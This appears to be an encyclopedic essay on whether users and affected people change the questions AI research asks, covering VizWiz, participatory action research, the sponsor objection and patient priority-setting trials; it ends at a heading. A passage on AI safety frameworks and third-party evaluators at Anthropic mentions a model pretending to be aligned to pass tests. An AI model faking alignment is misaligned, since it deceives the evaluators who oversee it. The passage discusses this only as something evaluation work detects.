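# Whether user participation changes which questions AI research asks

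## What it means to change a research question, and who sets the questions in AI

Participatory AI research is research on AI systems in which people who use or are affected by those systems take part as more than subjects. They may label data, report harms, comment on a design or help researchers plan a study. The practice draws on older traditions such as participatory action research, which promises participants a say in choosing the question. Its critics answer that funders have usually chosen the question already. Interest had grown so much that Data & Society (2023), a research institute in New York, wrote of a "participatory turn" in AI, with methods ranging from focus groups and bug bounties to citizens' juries. Researchers can use nearly all of these methods without changing what they set out to learn, so counting participatory projects reveals little about who chose the questions.

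### Users, affected people and sponsors

A *user* operates or talks to an AI system directly. An *affected person* is anyone whose life the system changes, whether or not they use it. When a welfare office scores families with an algorithm, the caseworker who reads the score is the user, and the family is affected. The caseworker may want research on whether the score is easy to read, while the family may want research on whether the office should be scoring anyone. Data & Society notes that the people an algorithm affects most are often not its users, as with policing technology, and that companies mostly consult people about ease of use. Young (2025) writes in *Participatory AI?* that projects meant to improve an existing product tend to concentrate on users and give people fewer chances to change the system's premise.

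*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) instead distinguishes stakeholders by their relationship to a particular system. Primary stakeholders are the people a system clearly and directly affects, including end users and, for instance, parents in a child-welfare case. Secondary stakeholders influence AI and are influenced by it without a direct relationship to any particular system, like the Hollywood writers who went on strike over the threat to their jobs. Both the parents and the writers count as affected people here, but the parents are much easier to invite because the agency has their addresses on file.

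A *sponsor* is the company, agency or funder that pays for or commissions a study. In AI, the sponsor may also have built the system being tested and may employ the people testing it.

### Four levels of change

A *research question* is the question a single study is designed to answer. A *research agenda* is the set of questions that a laboratory, funder or field chooses to work on. *Problem formulation* is the stage when someone turns a practical concern into a question or task that researchers can study.

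Suppose a hospital worries about missed appointments. Researchers could predict which patients will miss them, or ask why patients miss them. Predicting leads to a model, and perhaps to double-booking the patients it flags, while asking why may lead researchers to look at bus timetables and childcare. Both questions address the same worry, but someone picks one before the study starts, quite possibly without noticing the other. Data & Society lists asking communities to formulate the problem as one form of participation that can give them more control over the systems they live with.

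Participants could leave a mark on the hospital's study in several places:

| Level | What changes | In the hospital's study |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The material that researchers collect or label | Patients correct records that wrongly list them as absent |
| Measures | What researchers count as success or harm | Researchers also count how long double-booked patients wait |
| Question | What the study sets out to find | The study asks why patients miss appointments |
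| Agenda | Which questions a laboratory, funder or field works on | The funder moves money from prediction to transport and access |

This four-level scale is rough and original to this reference. It does not rank changes by worth, since a corrected record may help a patient more than a reworded question. It also does not measure how much say participants had, because they can cause a change high on the scale without having a vote, or have a vote and use it on details.

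*Refusal*, the conclusion that nobody should build or use a system or carry out a study, belongs to the top two levels. Patients who persuade the hospital to drop the prediction study have affected the question, and if they persuade the funder to stop paying for such predictions anywhere, they have affected the agenda. Organisers who don't allow for refusal will tend to record it as a comment on the data or the measures, and then report that they have addressed it.

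### A test for a changed question

Two checks apply to any claim that participants changed a question. The first is a counterfactual check of whether anyone would have asked the question without them. If this is skipped, participants get credit for whatever the researchers had already planned. The second is a survival check of whether the change lasted into work that somebody funded and finished. Without it, a workshop that produced an admirable list of questions counts as a success even if nobody ever worked on them. In the case of a refusal, the evidence of survival is a grant that stopped or a system that never went live.

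The counterfactual check is harder because nobody can rerun the same study without the participants. An investigator can compare a dated grant application with the final protocol, search earlier papers for the same question, or compare similar projects with and without participants. Each method leaves doubt, because a question may already be under discussion in the field, and participants who raise it at a meeting may be only a month ahead of the researchers.

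No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Trials in health research can compare studies with and without patient involvement, but their results may not carry over to AI, and they usually randomise a procedure within a study whose question is already set. Surveys can show that users and researchers want different things studied, but not whether anyone acted on the difference. Reviews of published projects depend on what researchers chose to report, and may miss projects that participants persuaded the organisers to drop. Interviews provide more detail about the compromises, though mostly from the organisers' perspective.

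Researchers can sometimes trace a developer's public consultation through to a finished product, but the developer has usually picked the topic. A close study of one algorithm shows the order of events but not how typical they were. When users started the research themselves, there is little doubt that the question was theirs, and the harder part is the survival check.

### Who sets the questions in AI safety and evaluation

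*AI evaluation* is the systematic testing of what an AI system does, how well, and with what harms. For the most capable models, much of what gets tested comes from safety frameworks, which are policies in which a developer names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and commits to checking whether its models come close. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the three earliest detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The frameworks covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running) and the automation of AI research. Once a company sets a threshold, somebody has to build a test for it, and staff time and contracts follow. A benefits chatbot that gives wrong advice to thousands of claimants crosses no such threshold,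 so although researchers may well study it, they will need a different reason and separate funding.

The list has changed little. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). By November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had outlined legislation whose principles include risk assessment and testing. If lawmakers pass such legislation, the law will require companies to study questions that began in company policy. Developers and specialists chose these questions. They may be the right ones, and a poll of chatbot users would be a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

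Public funders often specify topics as well. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a grant programme that opened in 2025, lists the research areas where it wants proposals, much as safety experts publish agendas for one another. Applicants have some freedom within an area but less say in which areas are listed.

Benchmarks also set research questions, though less visibly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, so that results from different laboratories can be compared. Researchers who want that comparison adopt the benchmark's question along with its data. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) observe in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* that in computer vision a large public dataset typically comes before progress on a problem. If so, whoever assembles the dataset has a good deal of influence over what the field does next.

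AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that the logic of a few dominant firms has defined AI as a field. It also points out that the belief that bigger models are better neatly fits the interests of the companies that hold most of the computing power and data. This is weak evidence that those companies set the research direction, since firms can profit from a direction they did not impose. But it is a reason to ask who would fund research on a question that no large firm wants answered.

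In the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators, rather than users, gained a larger role at AI companies. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of third-party evaluators employee-like access. They are to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes, roughly whether these produce the behaviour the developer intends. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

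In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can demand narrow redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the company's four conditions for such evaluators: independence, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned. The expertise requirement is sensible, but it rules out almost everyone who uses Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. METR may well change which questions Anthropic has to face, but that influence would belong to professionals the company selected,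 and CNA reports that experts already worry about that selection.

### VizWiz: data that raised a question

Real research can be hard to place on the four levels, as an older case from computer vision shows. In visual question answering, a program answers a question in ordinary language about a picture. By 2018 there were at least fourteen datasets for training and testing such programs, and Gurari and colleagues tabulated where the questions came from. In seven of the fourteen, crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, had written at least some of the questions. In the others, the questions came from in-house participants or from software that filled in templates. The pictures came from existing photo collections or from computer graphics. The people who wrote questions could see the image, and none of them needed the answer. Nearly all of these datasets were built on the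 assumption that the picture contained the answer.

VizWiz began as a phone application for blind people. Users took a photograph and spoke a question about it, and someone elsewhere replied. According to the survey *From Image to Language* (2023), the early version relied on paid crowd workers. The application was released publicly in May 2011, and over four years 11,045 people used it to ask 72,205 questions. Users agreed to let researchers share 48,169 of these anonymously. Gurari and colleagues removed voices, faces, addresses and fragments of speech, which left 31,173 questions, and then paid ten crowd workers to write new answers to each one.

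The procedure had to change because a blind photographer cannot check whether the label is in focus or a finger covers the lens. The researchers gave the crowd workers two extra replies: "unsuitable image" for a picture too poor to use, and "unanswerable" for a picture that didn't show what was needed to answer, such as the oven dial when the user asked for the oven's temperature. For 28.63 percent of the questions, at least half of the ten answers were one of these two replies.

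Three leading models, trained on a standard dataset of questions from crowd workers, scored about 0.14 on VizWiz, compared with 0.75 for people. Training on VizWiz raised their scores to about 0.47. Calculations from the published figures show that roughly three quarters of this improvement came from the unanswerable questions, on which the models went from 6 or 7 percent correct to between 77 and 81 percent. They had mainly learned to recognize when a question could not be answered from the picture.

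Gurari and colleagues therefore set a separate task of predicting whether a question can be answered from a given picture. They scored programs by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program ranks the unanswerable cases above the answerable ones. The only publicly available program for a similar purpose scored 30.6, barely better than the score of about 29 that a random ranking would get, which equals the percentage of unanswerable cases. The best new program scored 71.7.

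By the counterfactual check, blind people partly changed the question. A few earlier datasets had already paired good photographs with irrelevant questions and asked programs to spot the mismatch, so a version of the problem existed without blind photographers. But those datasets had no pictures too blurred or badly lit to answer a question from, and in VizWiz most of the predictive power came from the image alone. The everyday form of the question came from the users' photographs.

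The blind participants still had little authority. They decided what to photograph, what to ask and whether to share it. The researchers decided that answerability should become a task, with money from the US National Science Foundation, New York State, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To protect people's privacy, the researchers also removed prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail, which a blind person may badly need to have read aloud. The paper suggests creating artificial examples to fill the gap. The work produced a new measure and a largely new question, but no blind user was asked about the new task. Classifying the participants as either setting the agenda or only supplying data would miss one of these facts.

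The survival check gives a clearer result. The public challenge built on VizWiz kept answerability as one of its two tasks, and a captioning dataset followed. Researchers also still study image quality. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) evaluates how it affects the product descriptions that newer models write. For *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), visually impaired people listed the problems they had encountered with AI assistants, and participants in a later phase rated such problems. The study also tested models on a multilingual version of VizWiz.

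Elsewhere, the question has become separated from the blind users who prompted it. Researchers now study abstention, a model's ability to decline when it should not answer, as a general property. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) lists VizWiz among the abstention benchmarks and contrasts its real photographs with the masked or blanked-out images in others. It also criticizes these benchmarks for telling the model to look for unanswerable cases, which does not test whether it would abstain unprompted. *Lost in Contrast* (October 2026) still takes its abstention labels from the VizWiz crowd workers. It pairs VizWiz with a set of restaurant dishes for the model to name, and uses the blind users' photographs to check whether its results carry over to another task.

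## Participatory action research and the objection that sponsors keep the question

The blind photographers behind VizWiz changed a research question although nobody had invited them to choose one. Practitioners of participatory action research think the people concerned should be invited to help choose the question, carry out the inquiry and act on what they find. The founders of the tradition differed a good deal over how much say those people should have in the choice.

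### Who chose the question in the founding projects

Kurt Lewin, a German-American psychologist, coined the term "action research" in 1944. He described it as a spiral in which people plan an action, carry it out, find out what it did and plan again, but this description doesn't specify who does the planning.

At Harwood, a pyjama maker that opened a factory in rural Virginia in 1939, the company and the researchers set the question. The new workers were women with no factory experience, output was low, and many of them left. *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* (Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen, 2017) reconstructs the experiments that Lewin's former doctoral students ran there until 1946. Alex Bavelas picked a few of the most productive machine operators and met them for half an hour several times a week. The operators compared their ways of working,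 voted on suggestions and named changes that management would have to make, which management accepted. Lewin held that talk alone would not change what people did, and that a group had to end by making a decision.

In a later experiment, John French, a researcher, and Lester Coch, the personnel manager, compared groups of workers who had different amounts of say over a change of job. In the groups where every member took part, workers first heard why the change was necessary, then helped design the new methods and set the piece rates. Their output rose to about 15 percent above its old level. French also reported that workers who participated more showed less aggression towards managers and left less often, which he took as a sign of satisfaction. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen doubt this, because workers who suspected the researchers of talking to management would have kept quiet, and workers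 with no other employer nearby would have stayed. They also found no evidence that workers helped design an experiment or set its goal, and apparently nobody asked the workers whether they wanted to take part. French's stated reason was that production was the main objective of industry and a field experiment had to serve it.

The Harwood workers had a real vote on how to make more pyjamas but no influence on the research question. Nobody asked them what else might be worth finding out about the factory.

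Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who taught adults to read, gave learners a large share in choosing what they studied. In the method he set out in *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, published in English in 1970, investigators and local volunteers observe daily life in a district and turn what they see into pictures of familiar situations. Residents discuss the pictures in groups, and the course takes its themes from what they say. The professionals keep some control over the choice because they prepare the pictures and can add themes where they think the residents have missed a connection.

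Orlando Fals Borda, a Colombian sociologist, tied research to peasants' own organisations. He had studied peasant communities in Boyacá, in the Andes, and in the 1970s he worked with a movement fighting for land on the Caribbean coast. He and his colleagues helped its members recover the history of earlier land struggles for use in the current one. He urged trained researchers to treat communities as full partners and not to impose their own techniques, and in 1977 he helped organise the first conference devoted explicitly to participatory action research, in Cartagena. In this version of participatory action research, the question comes from an existing conflict, and a researcher who takes it up also takes a side.

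### One cycle, as Norwegian metalworkers ran it

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union came closer to the full promise than Harwood did, and its project is easy to follow step by step. The most detailed account comes from a participant, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, who admits that such a story easily makes its teller the hero. Nygaard, in *How many basic choices do we really make?*, recalls that companies were using Simula, a programming language he had helped create, to reorganise production, mostly to the workers' cost. In 1967 he approached the trade unions. The project then went through these steps:

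1. People with a shared problem discuss it. Unionists from workshops, chemical plants, hotels and offices met to consider what computers would do to their members' jobs, with Nygaard as the only researcher among them. They concluded that the existing teaching material reflected managers' aims and that somebody would have to do research to produce an alternative.
2. They state a topic and look for money. In 1970 the union's convention voted to ask Norway's industrial research council for a grant to evaluate planning, control and data processing from the standpoint of organised labour. The council handed the application to a committee with offices in the employers' association's building, and there were attempts to take control of the project. The union got the grant anyway, and the Norwegian Computing Center, where Nygaard worked, got the contract. The union set the question in its broad form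 here, before any research had begun.
3. The partners choose sites and make a plan. Two researchers worked with local unions at four companies, whose managers let them see the planning and data systems. In the spring of 1971 the researchers proposed to examine those systems, interview members about what they wanted from them, and write guidelines. The union side received the plan well.
4. Somebody checks whether the plan serves the people concerned. Over the summer Nygaard came to think that it would produce some reports and two well-informed researchers, and leave the local unions no better able to act. The researchers asked the steering committee to scrap it and adopt a new definition of success: "We will regard as results actions carried out by the trade unions". The researchers insisted on a vote, and the committee agreed unanimously.
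5. Participants choose the particular questions. About 30 members at each site formed groups of six to eight, and each local union selected the tasks it wanted done. Here the question took its detailed form.
6. They investigate and act. Members wrote much of the reports themselves and presented them to their colleagues, who took the important decisions under the union's ordinary rules. One local union studied a production control system in depth and succeeded in getting it modified. Another drew up a programme for planning its own work.
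7. They look at what happened and begin again. The unions carried on after the researchers and the project money had gone, and each new round gave them another chance to change the question.

Lewin's spiral starts at about the third step of the research, after the meetings and the grant application that did much to decide whose question it would address.

The union has a good claim to the question under the counterfactual check. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe the project as the first major one that a Norwegian union had conducted without employers taking part, and the research council had never received such an application. The change of plan in 1971 complicates that claim. The researchers proposed making the union's own actions the measure of success, while the union had been content with the old plan.

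The evidence on survival is also favourable, though people dispute how much the project caused. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995), in *User Participation and Democracy*, list technology agreements, textbooks and training courses among its results. In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed an agreement that gave unions a right to information about computer systems and a part in introducing them. Nygaard later counted about 2,000 union stewards who specialised in such systems. But unions and employers had also been running a joint programme on workplace democracy, which contributed to a new law on the working environment. Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler argued in 1992 that the Scandinavian research had little or no effect on society. Bjerknes and Bratteteig joined that debate to discuss the ideas behind the projects and left the practical results mostly to others.

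### Scales for who controls research

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the United States government on urban programmes, published the best-known scale, an eight-rung "ladder of citizen participation", in 1969. On the bottom two rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials manage people while appearing to involve them. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because citizens may hear and speak but officials still make the decision. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), citizens can respectively bargain, hold most of the votes, or run the programme. Arnstein objected that officials who share no power can claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit.

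A project can be hard to place on a single rung of the ladder. At Harwood, the operators were something like partners in choosing the methods, but management only informed them of the goal.

Stephen Biggs studied how national agricultural research systems worked with poor farmers, and in 1989 he distinguished four modes of doing so. He sorted them by the relationship between farmers and scientists, so the last column below is an inference from his descriptions.

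| Mode | What farmers do | Who is likely to set the question |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Provide land or services for the scientists' trial | Scientists |
| Consultative | Describe their problems, which scientists then try to solve | Scientists, after listening |
| Collaborative | Work with scientists as partners in the research | Both, though scientists may arrive with a topic |
| Collegiate | Continue their own experiments with scientists' support | Farmers |

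Participants with more control over a study do not always have more influence on its question. A farmer who is only consulted may redirect a whole trial by mentioning a pest the scientists had not considered, while one who collaborates on a fertiliser study for three seasons may never get the chance to ask whether fertiliser was the problem.

Andrea Cornwall and Rachel Jewkes addressed this objection in *What is participatory research?* (1995) by asking who holds power at each stage of research, including the choice of topic. They wrote that funders' priorities, institutions' agendas and professional interests influence the topic in conventional research, whereas local priorities should influence it in participatory research. Both kinds can use the same interviews or maps. They also pointed out that communities do not always want full control, which is understandable when the work is unpaid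 and the benefit uncertain.

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Its examples of work include labelling pictures, solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and carrying a phone whose movements feed a traffic forecast. People often do this work without consent, pay or even awareness. Consultation means short projects in which designers ask people for their views. Participation as justice, which includes participatory action research, requires long partnerships based on mutual benefit. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) argues that people participate only if they know they are participating. On that view, much of what Sloane and colleagues call work is data extraction, so there would be little point in asking whether it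 changed anyone's research question by consent.

### The sponsor objection, premise by premise

The critics' argument has the following steps:

1. A funder grants money for a stated topic.
2. The organisers recruit participants after they have the money.
3. Participants can alter only what is still open by then.
4. They therefore refine the sponsor's question, and by taking part they make it look more legitimate.

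The objection applies even if everyone acts in good faith. A researcher may sincerely want to hear what people think and still be unable to offer them a different study, because the grant pays for this one.

Critics of development aid had made much of this case by 2001, when Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari edited *Participation: The New Tyranny?* Aid agencies had by then made participation routine. The editors asked whether facilitators were overriding legitimate local decision-making, whether group meetings strengthened the already powerful, and whether participatory methods had pushed out better ones. In one chapter, David Mosse, an anthropologist who had worked on a farming project in western India, described how villagers' stated needs came to match what the project could deliver. This problem is more awkward than a closed agenda because the sponsor need not forbid any question if people can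 guess which requests will succeed, and the minutes will show villagers choosing freely.

Sloane and colleagues explain why a company might recruit participants late and briefly. Long partnerships cost money and may expose intellectual property, so designers consult people in short episodes. A company may find it worthwhile to involve people early in a product's development, but it then expects to sell the product in new places without paying for participation there, so people in those places receive a finished system. The paper also gives an example from city planning, where some authorities require a public workshop before they approve a project, and experts may hold the workshop but ignore what they hear. Sloane and colleagues call such practices "participation-washing". They argue from examples and earlier literature and do not count cases, so their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't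 show how common these practices are in AI.

The legitimacy part of the objection has a colonial precedent. Birhane and colleagues recall that British administrators in the 1920s governed parts of Africa through local chiefs and rules, and claimed legitimacy from this apparent participation. Their much milder example from AI is the Data Cards Playbook, a set of exercises and templates that help teams document a dataset with the people who will use it. Its participants have fixed roles and clear tasks, with little room to discuss what the data is for. They might improve the documentation of a dataset that somebody then uses to target refugees. Six of the critique's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so companies do employ people who make this criticism, though that doesn't show whether the companies act on it.

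### How well the premises hold

The objection overlooks that a sponsor can set a topic without setting the question. A grant for research on missed hospital appointments could pay for predicting them or explaining them, and if the funder leaves that choice open, participants who join after the grant is awarded can still change the question. The Norwegian council's grant was broad enough for the researchers to discard their whole plan in the first year. But this flexibility benefits whoever runs the study. In Norway the researchers used it first and then gave some of it to the local unions. If they had wanted to keep their original plan, the same grant would have paid for a set of guidelines.

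Organisers often recruit participants late for practical reasons, but they can avoid doing so. The metalworkers' project followed about three years of lectures and discussions. It is hard to imagine similar preparation with families scored by a welfare algorithm, for example, who may not know each other or know that the score exists. Even when participants are involved early, the funder still judges the application. Applicants who know a committee's preferences will write to suit them, much as the villagers in Mosse's account asked for what the project could provide.

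How much participants can still change depends heavily on the length of the project. In participatory action research, participants are supposed to review the results and revise the question, so a second cycle can undo choices made in the first. The short consultations that Sloane and colleagues describe end before that stage.

Participants can also reopen a closed question by refusing. Birhane and colleagues treat deliberate abstention and collective refusal as forms of participation, and their clearest case is Māori control of language data. In 2018 Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then kept the recordings from companies. They wanted to build any technology based on the data themselves and to have it benefit Māori directly. They could enforce this because they held the recordings. Someone who objects after giving a company her data has much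 less bargaining power.

Giving participants the money, as happened in Norway, is the most direct answer to the objection. But a union that holds a grant becomes a sponsor itself, and workers outside the union, or members who disagree with its leaders, may be just as unable to change the research question.

An organisation that the sponsor does not control may also matter more than money. Arnstein thought partnerships worked best where citizens had such an organisation, with leaders who answered to it and enough funds to hire and fire their own experts. Nygaard reports that around 80 percent of Norwegian workers belonged to unions, and he credits the unions' strength for employers agreeing to open their systems to the project. Such access matters in AI because the company that owns a model can often decide what outsiders may examine. Participants with their own grant and question could still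 be unable to see the usage records they need.

An outside organisation also changes the bargain over legitimacy, because its representatives can walk out and tell their members why. Users whom a company recruits one by one have nobody to report back to and no way to call a meeting, and the company can keep describing their comments as the views of "users" after they leave.

Even an independent organisation that chooses its own research questions may not control how others use the results. Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people who organised their own research on machine translation for African languages, voted on its meeting agendas and let members move between roles. Birhane and colleagues praise this but warn that companies with more computing power could profit from the resulting data and tools while speakers of these languages gain little.

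### When the participants' own questions are the problem

Participants would not always ask better questions than sponsors do, though critics of sponsors tend to assume they would. UTOPIA, which followed the metalworkers' project, ran from 1981 to 1984 with the Nordic Graphical Union. Researchers and skilled graphical workers designed computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. They tried out ideas using cardboard boxes as printers and large drawings as screens, because abstract system descriptions had not helped the workers take part. On the scales above, this was a strong form of participation.

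The newspapers also employed typists, mostly women, who keyed in the text that journalists had written on typewriters. These jobs would disappear once journalists used computers. Two researchers had argued in 1983 that the typists could take over some of the graphical workers' tasks, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found it hard to see any effect of that argument in the work agreements the project approved. They conclude that UTOPIA supported graphical workers at the expense of women and unskilled men. Bjerknes and Bratteteig belonged to another branch of the same research tradition, so they were not neutral, but the typists' absence from the design is hard to dismiss. The tools did not last, because the supplier ran short of money before it had a commercial product.

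A union has members and elections, but an open invitation to "the community" may reach a less representative group. Birhane and colleagues note that the people it misses are typically the worst off, those who read with difficulty, and those without time or contacts. They add that participation run by private organisers is no substitute for democratic government. If a law will force people to do something, a small workshop of volunteers should not decide what the state needs to know.

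Participants may also ask for too little. Nygaard dropped his plan to interview union members partly because he thought the interviews would have limited value until the members knew the systems well. People who have only seen a scheduling program's printout will probably ask for a clearer printout. The local groups had to learn before they could choose well, which takes months that a sponsor may not pay for. Whoever teaches the participants can also teach them to ask what researchers already ask. The Norwegian unionists worried about this and declined to study the standard courses for programmers and managers.

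Participants may also ask questions that no study can answer. A patient may want to know whether a double-booked clinic caused her mother's late diagnosis. Researchers can estimate how often double-booking delays diagnoses across thousands of patients, which is useful but doesn't answer her question. Someone, usually a researcher, has to translate her question into one that a study can address. Professionals can regain control of the question at this point without anyone noticing, so careful researchers would keep the original wording next to the translation and ask the patient whether the new question still interests her.

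### What the objection predicts

If the sponsor objection is right, participation will mostly change data and measures in projects where a sponsor funds a stated topic and then recruits participants. It should seldom change the research questions, and very rarely the agenda. Changes to questions and agendas should be more common where participants joined before the funding application, and more common still where they held the money or had their own organisation. The difference should be largest for questions that could embarrass the sponsor or cost it money, such as whether a company's product should exist, and smaller for questions that carry no such risk, such as how to make error messages clearer.

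The legitimacy claim needs separate evidence. If it is true, sponsors will advertise participation even where participants changed nothing substantial, and will play down refusals.

It would be evidence against the objection if participants recruited late replaced a sponsor's question with one the sponsor disliked, and the sponsor then paid to have the new question answered. One or two such cases would show that exceptions exist. If such cases were common, the claim that participants can alter only minor details would be false.

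A shortage of changed questions alone would not prove the critics right. The original question may have been a good one, or the researchers may have listened to people for years before they applied. An investigator could only tell these explanations apart with a record of what participants proposed and what the organisers dropped. Even that record would be hard to trust, because people who have guessed what a sponsor wants, as Mosse's villagers did, don't propose things the organisers would drop. It would be better to compare what people ask for inside a sponsor's project with what similar people choose to study when they start without a sponsor.

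## Trials and follow-up studies in health research

Health researchers have tested more directly than anyone in AI whether participants change research priorities. They have randomised communities to set priorities with or without patients, compared patients' questions with the trials under way, and checked years later whether anyone funded the questions that patients helped to rank. AI appears to have no comparable controlled study, such as one that gives similar teams the same choice of topics, brings users into half the teams and compares the results. Even within healthcare AI, Syversen, Umney and Howell (2025) report limited evidence that patients and the public are widely involved.

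### Priorities set with and without patients

*Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in Abitibi-Témiscamingue, a region of Quebec with 145,000 inhabitants and six local health centres. The trial was built on an exercise in 2010 and 2011, when the regional health authority required each centre to choose priorities for improving the care of chronic diseases such as diabetes. These were priorities for clinical care rather than research, but they mattered because they went into the centres' financial contracts with the authority.

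The researchers recruited 83 patients, some of them healthy adults, and 89 professionals from six centres. Patients at all six centres met for a day, described their experiences of care and each voted for five of 37 quality indicators. The researchers then randomly assigned three centres to involve patients. Professionals there saw the patients' votes, and five or six patients from each centre joined them for a two-day meeting to agree on a list. Professionals at the other three centres held a similar two-day meeting without patients and without seeing the votes.

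Centres that involved patients gave more weight to access to primary care, support for self-care, patients' participation in clinical decisions, and links with community organisations. Professionals who met alone gave more weight to reducing emergency visits, cooperation between healthcare organisations, and the technical management of single diseases. Patients had ranked a timely appointment second among the 37 indicators, but none of the professionals at the three centres without patients made it a priority.

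Boivin and colleagues also report a 41 percent increase in agreement between patients and professionals. They measured agreement as the correlation between the two groups' rankings, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.69 at the centres that involved patients, and from 0.18 to 0.19 at the others. The 41 percent is the difference between those two increases (0.42 minus 0.01), not a relative increase.

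Some of that agreement came from patients changing their minds. They initially valued respect and empathy, which professionals rarely chose, but during the meetings they moved towards self-care support, which professionals favoured. Professionals shifted as well, so this was not simply deference. But the trial can't show how much of the patients' shift came from good arguments and how much from being in a meeting with the people who treat them.

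No one at these meetings could add indicators to the list. The researchers had started from 1,489 published indicators, of which 801 met their criteria. Five experts (two physicians, two managers and an information specialist) rated these 801 partly on whether existing information systems could measure them. Nine patients and eleven professionals tested a draft, and the researchers added two indicators in response. On this report's scale, the patients in the trial changed the measures, within limits that experts and existing records had largely set.

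Involving patients added $9,427 per site, or 17 percent, to the cost of the exercise, and agreement took 10 percent longer to reach. These are modest increases for such a visible difference. The trial was small, with only six sites, and the health authority's backing may have helped. Boivin and colleagues did not follow the centres to see whether care changed. *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes*, a later systematic review, calls the trial the most rigorous study it found and notes the same gap.

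### Patients' questions and the trials that researchers ran

Comparisons of patients' questions with existing research bear more directly on which questions research asks. The best-known early one, by Tallon and colleagues in 2000, dealt with osteoarthritis of the knee. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) recount in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* that drug trials made up the vast majority of published treatment studies, but patients had little enthusiasm for more of them. Patients wanted better tests of physiotherapy, surgery, education and ways of coping with a painful condition.

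Rheumatologists, physiotherapists and general practitioners largely agreed with the patients, so the gap was between people who use research and people who produce it. A survey of physiotherapists alone might have revealed much of that gap. The study is therefore weaker evidence for the distinct value of involving patients than it first appears.

Crowe and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They counted the treatments mentioned in 149 priorities from 14 partnerships in which patients, carers and clinicians had ranked unanswered questions together. They then counted the treatments in random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials that recruited in the UK and were registered between 2003 and 2012. The figures below include the correction they published later the same year.

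| Type of treatment | Partnership priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological medicines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, therapies, exercise, diet, services and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Companies that sell drugs mostly test drugs, so the last column is unsurprising. The gap between the partnerships and the non-commercial trials is more informative, because the funders of those trials had no product to sell and still gave drugs twice the share that the partnerships did.

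The method probably exaggerates this gap somewhat. Crowe and colleagues put questions that named no treatment, such as which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, in the bottom row, although a drug trial might answer them. Partnerships also discard questions that good reviews have already settled. If researchers have spent decades testing drugs, fewer drug questions will be left to rank, even if patients care about drugs as much as anyone. Some of the study's researchers had also helped create or run the partnerships. But part of the gap is hard to attribute to these problems, because commercial trials almost never tested the therapies and services that dominated the partnerships' lists.

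Crowe and colleagues offer two explanations besides profit. Some questions may never occur to researchers, because patients and clinicians seldom help set agendas. Drug trials are also easier to design than trials of a talking therapy or a new way of running a clinic. An earlier study of British funding that they describe suggests that how funders choose projects matters too. Funders that mostly waited for researchers' proposals, such as the Medical Research Council and charities, paid mainly for drug trials and for work on cancer and heart disease. Health departments that chose topics first and then invited proposals supported a much wider range of research. Funders can apparently broaden an agenda by commissioning research, whether or not patients choose the topics.

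The mismatch also appears in some other areas, but not all. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* found that only about 20 percent of clinical research addressed the ten questions that mattered most to patients on or nearing dialysis and their caregivers. Four of the ten received virtually no attention. The study also criticises an earlier osteoarthritis comparison, evidently Tallon's, for not using an established method to find out what patients wanted.

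People with obsessive-compulsive disorder and researchers who study it agreed more closely. In *Research priorities set by people with OCD and OCD researchers*, both groups prioritized topics such as how the disorder develops and how well psychotherapy works. When patients named goals in their own words, 23 percent of the goals concerned psychotherapy and 11 percent concerned drug treatment. The study compared the two groups' stated priorities, so researchers who agree with patients in a questionnaire may still apply for funding to study something else.

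### How a priority-setting partnership works

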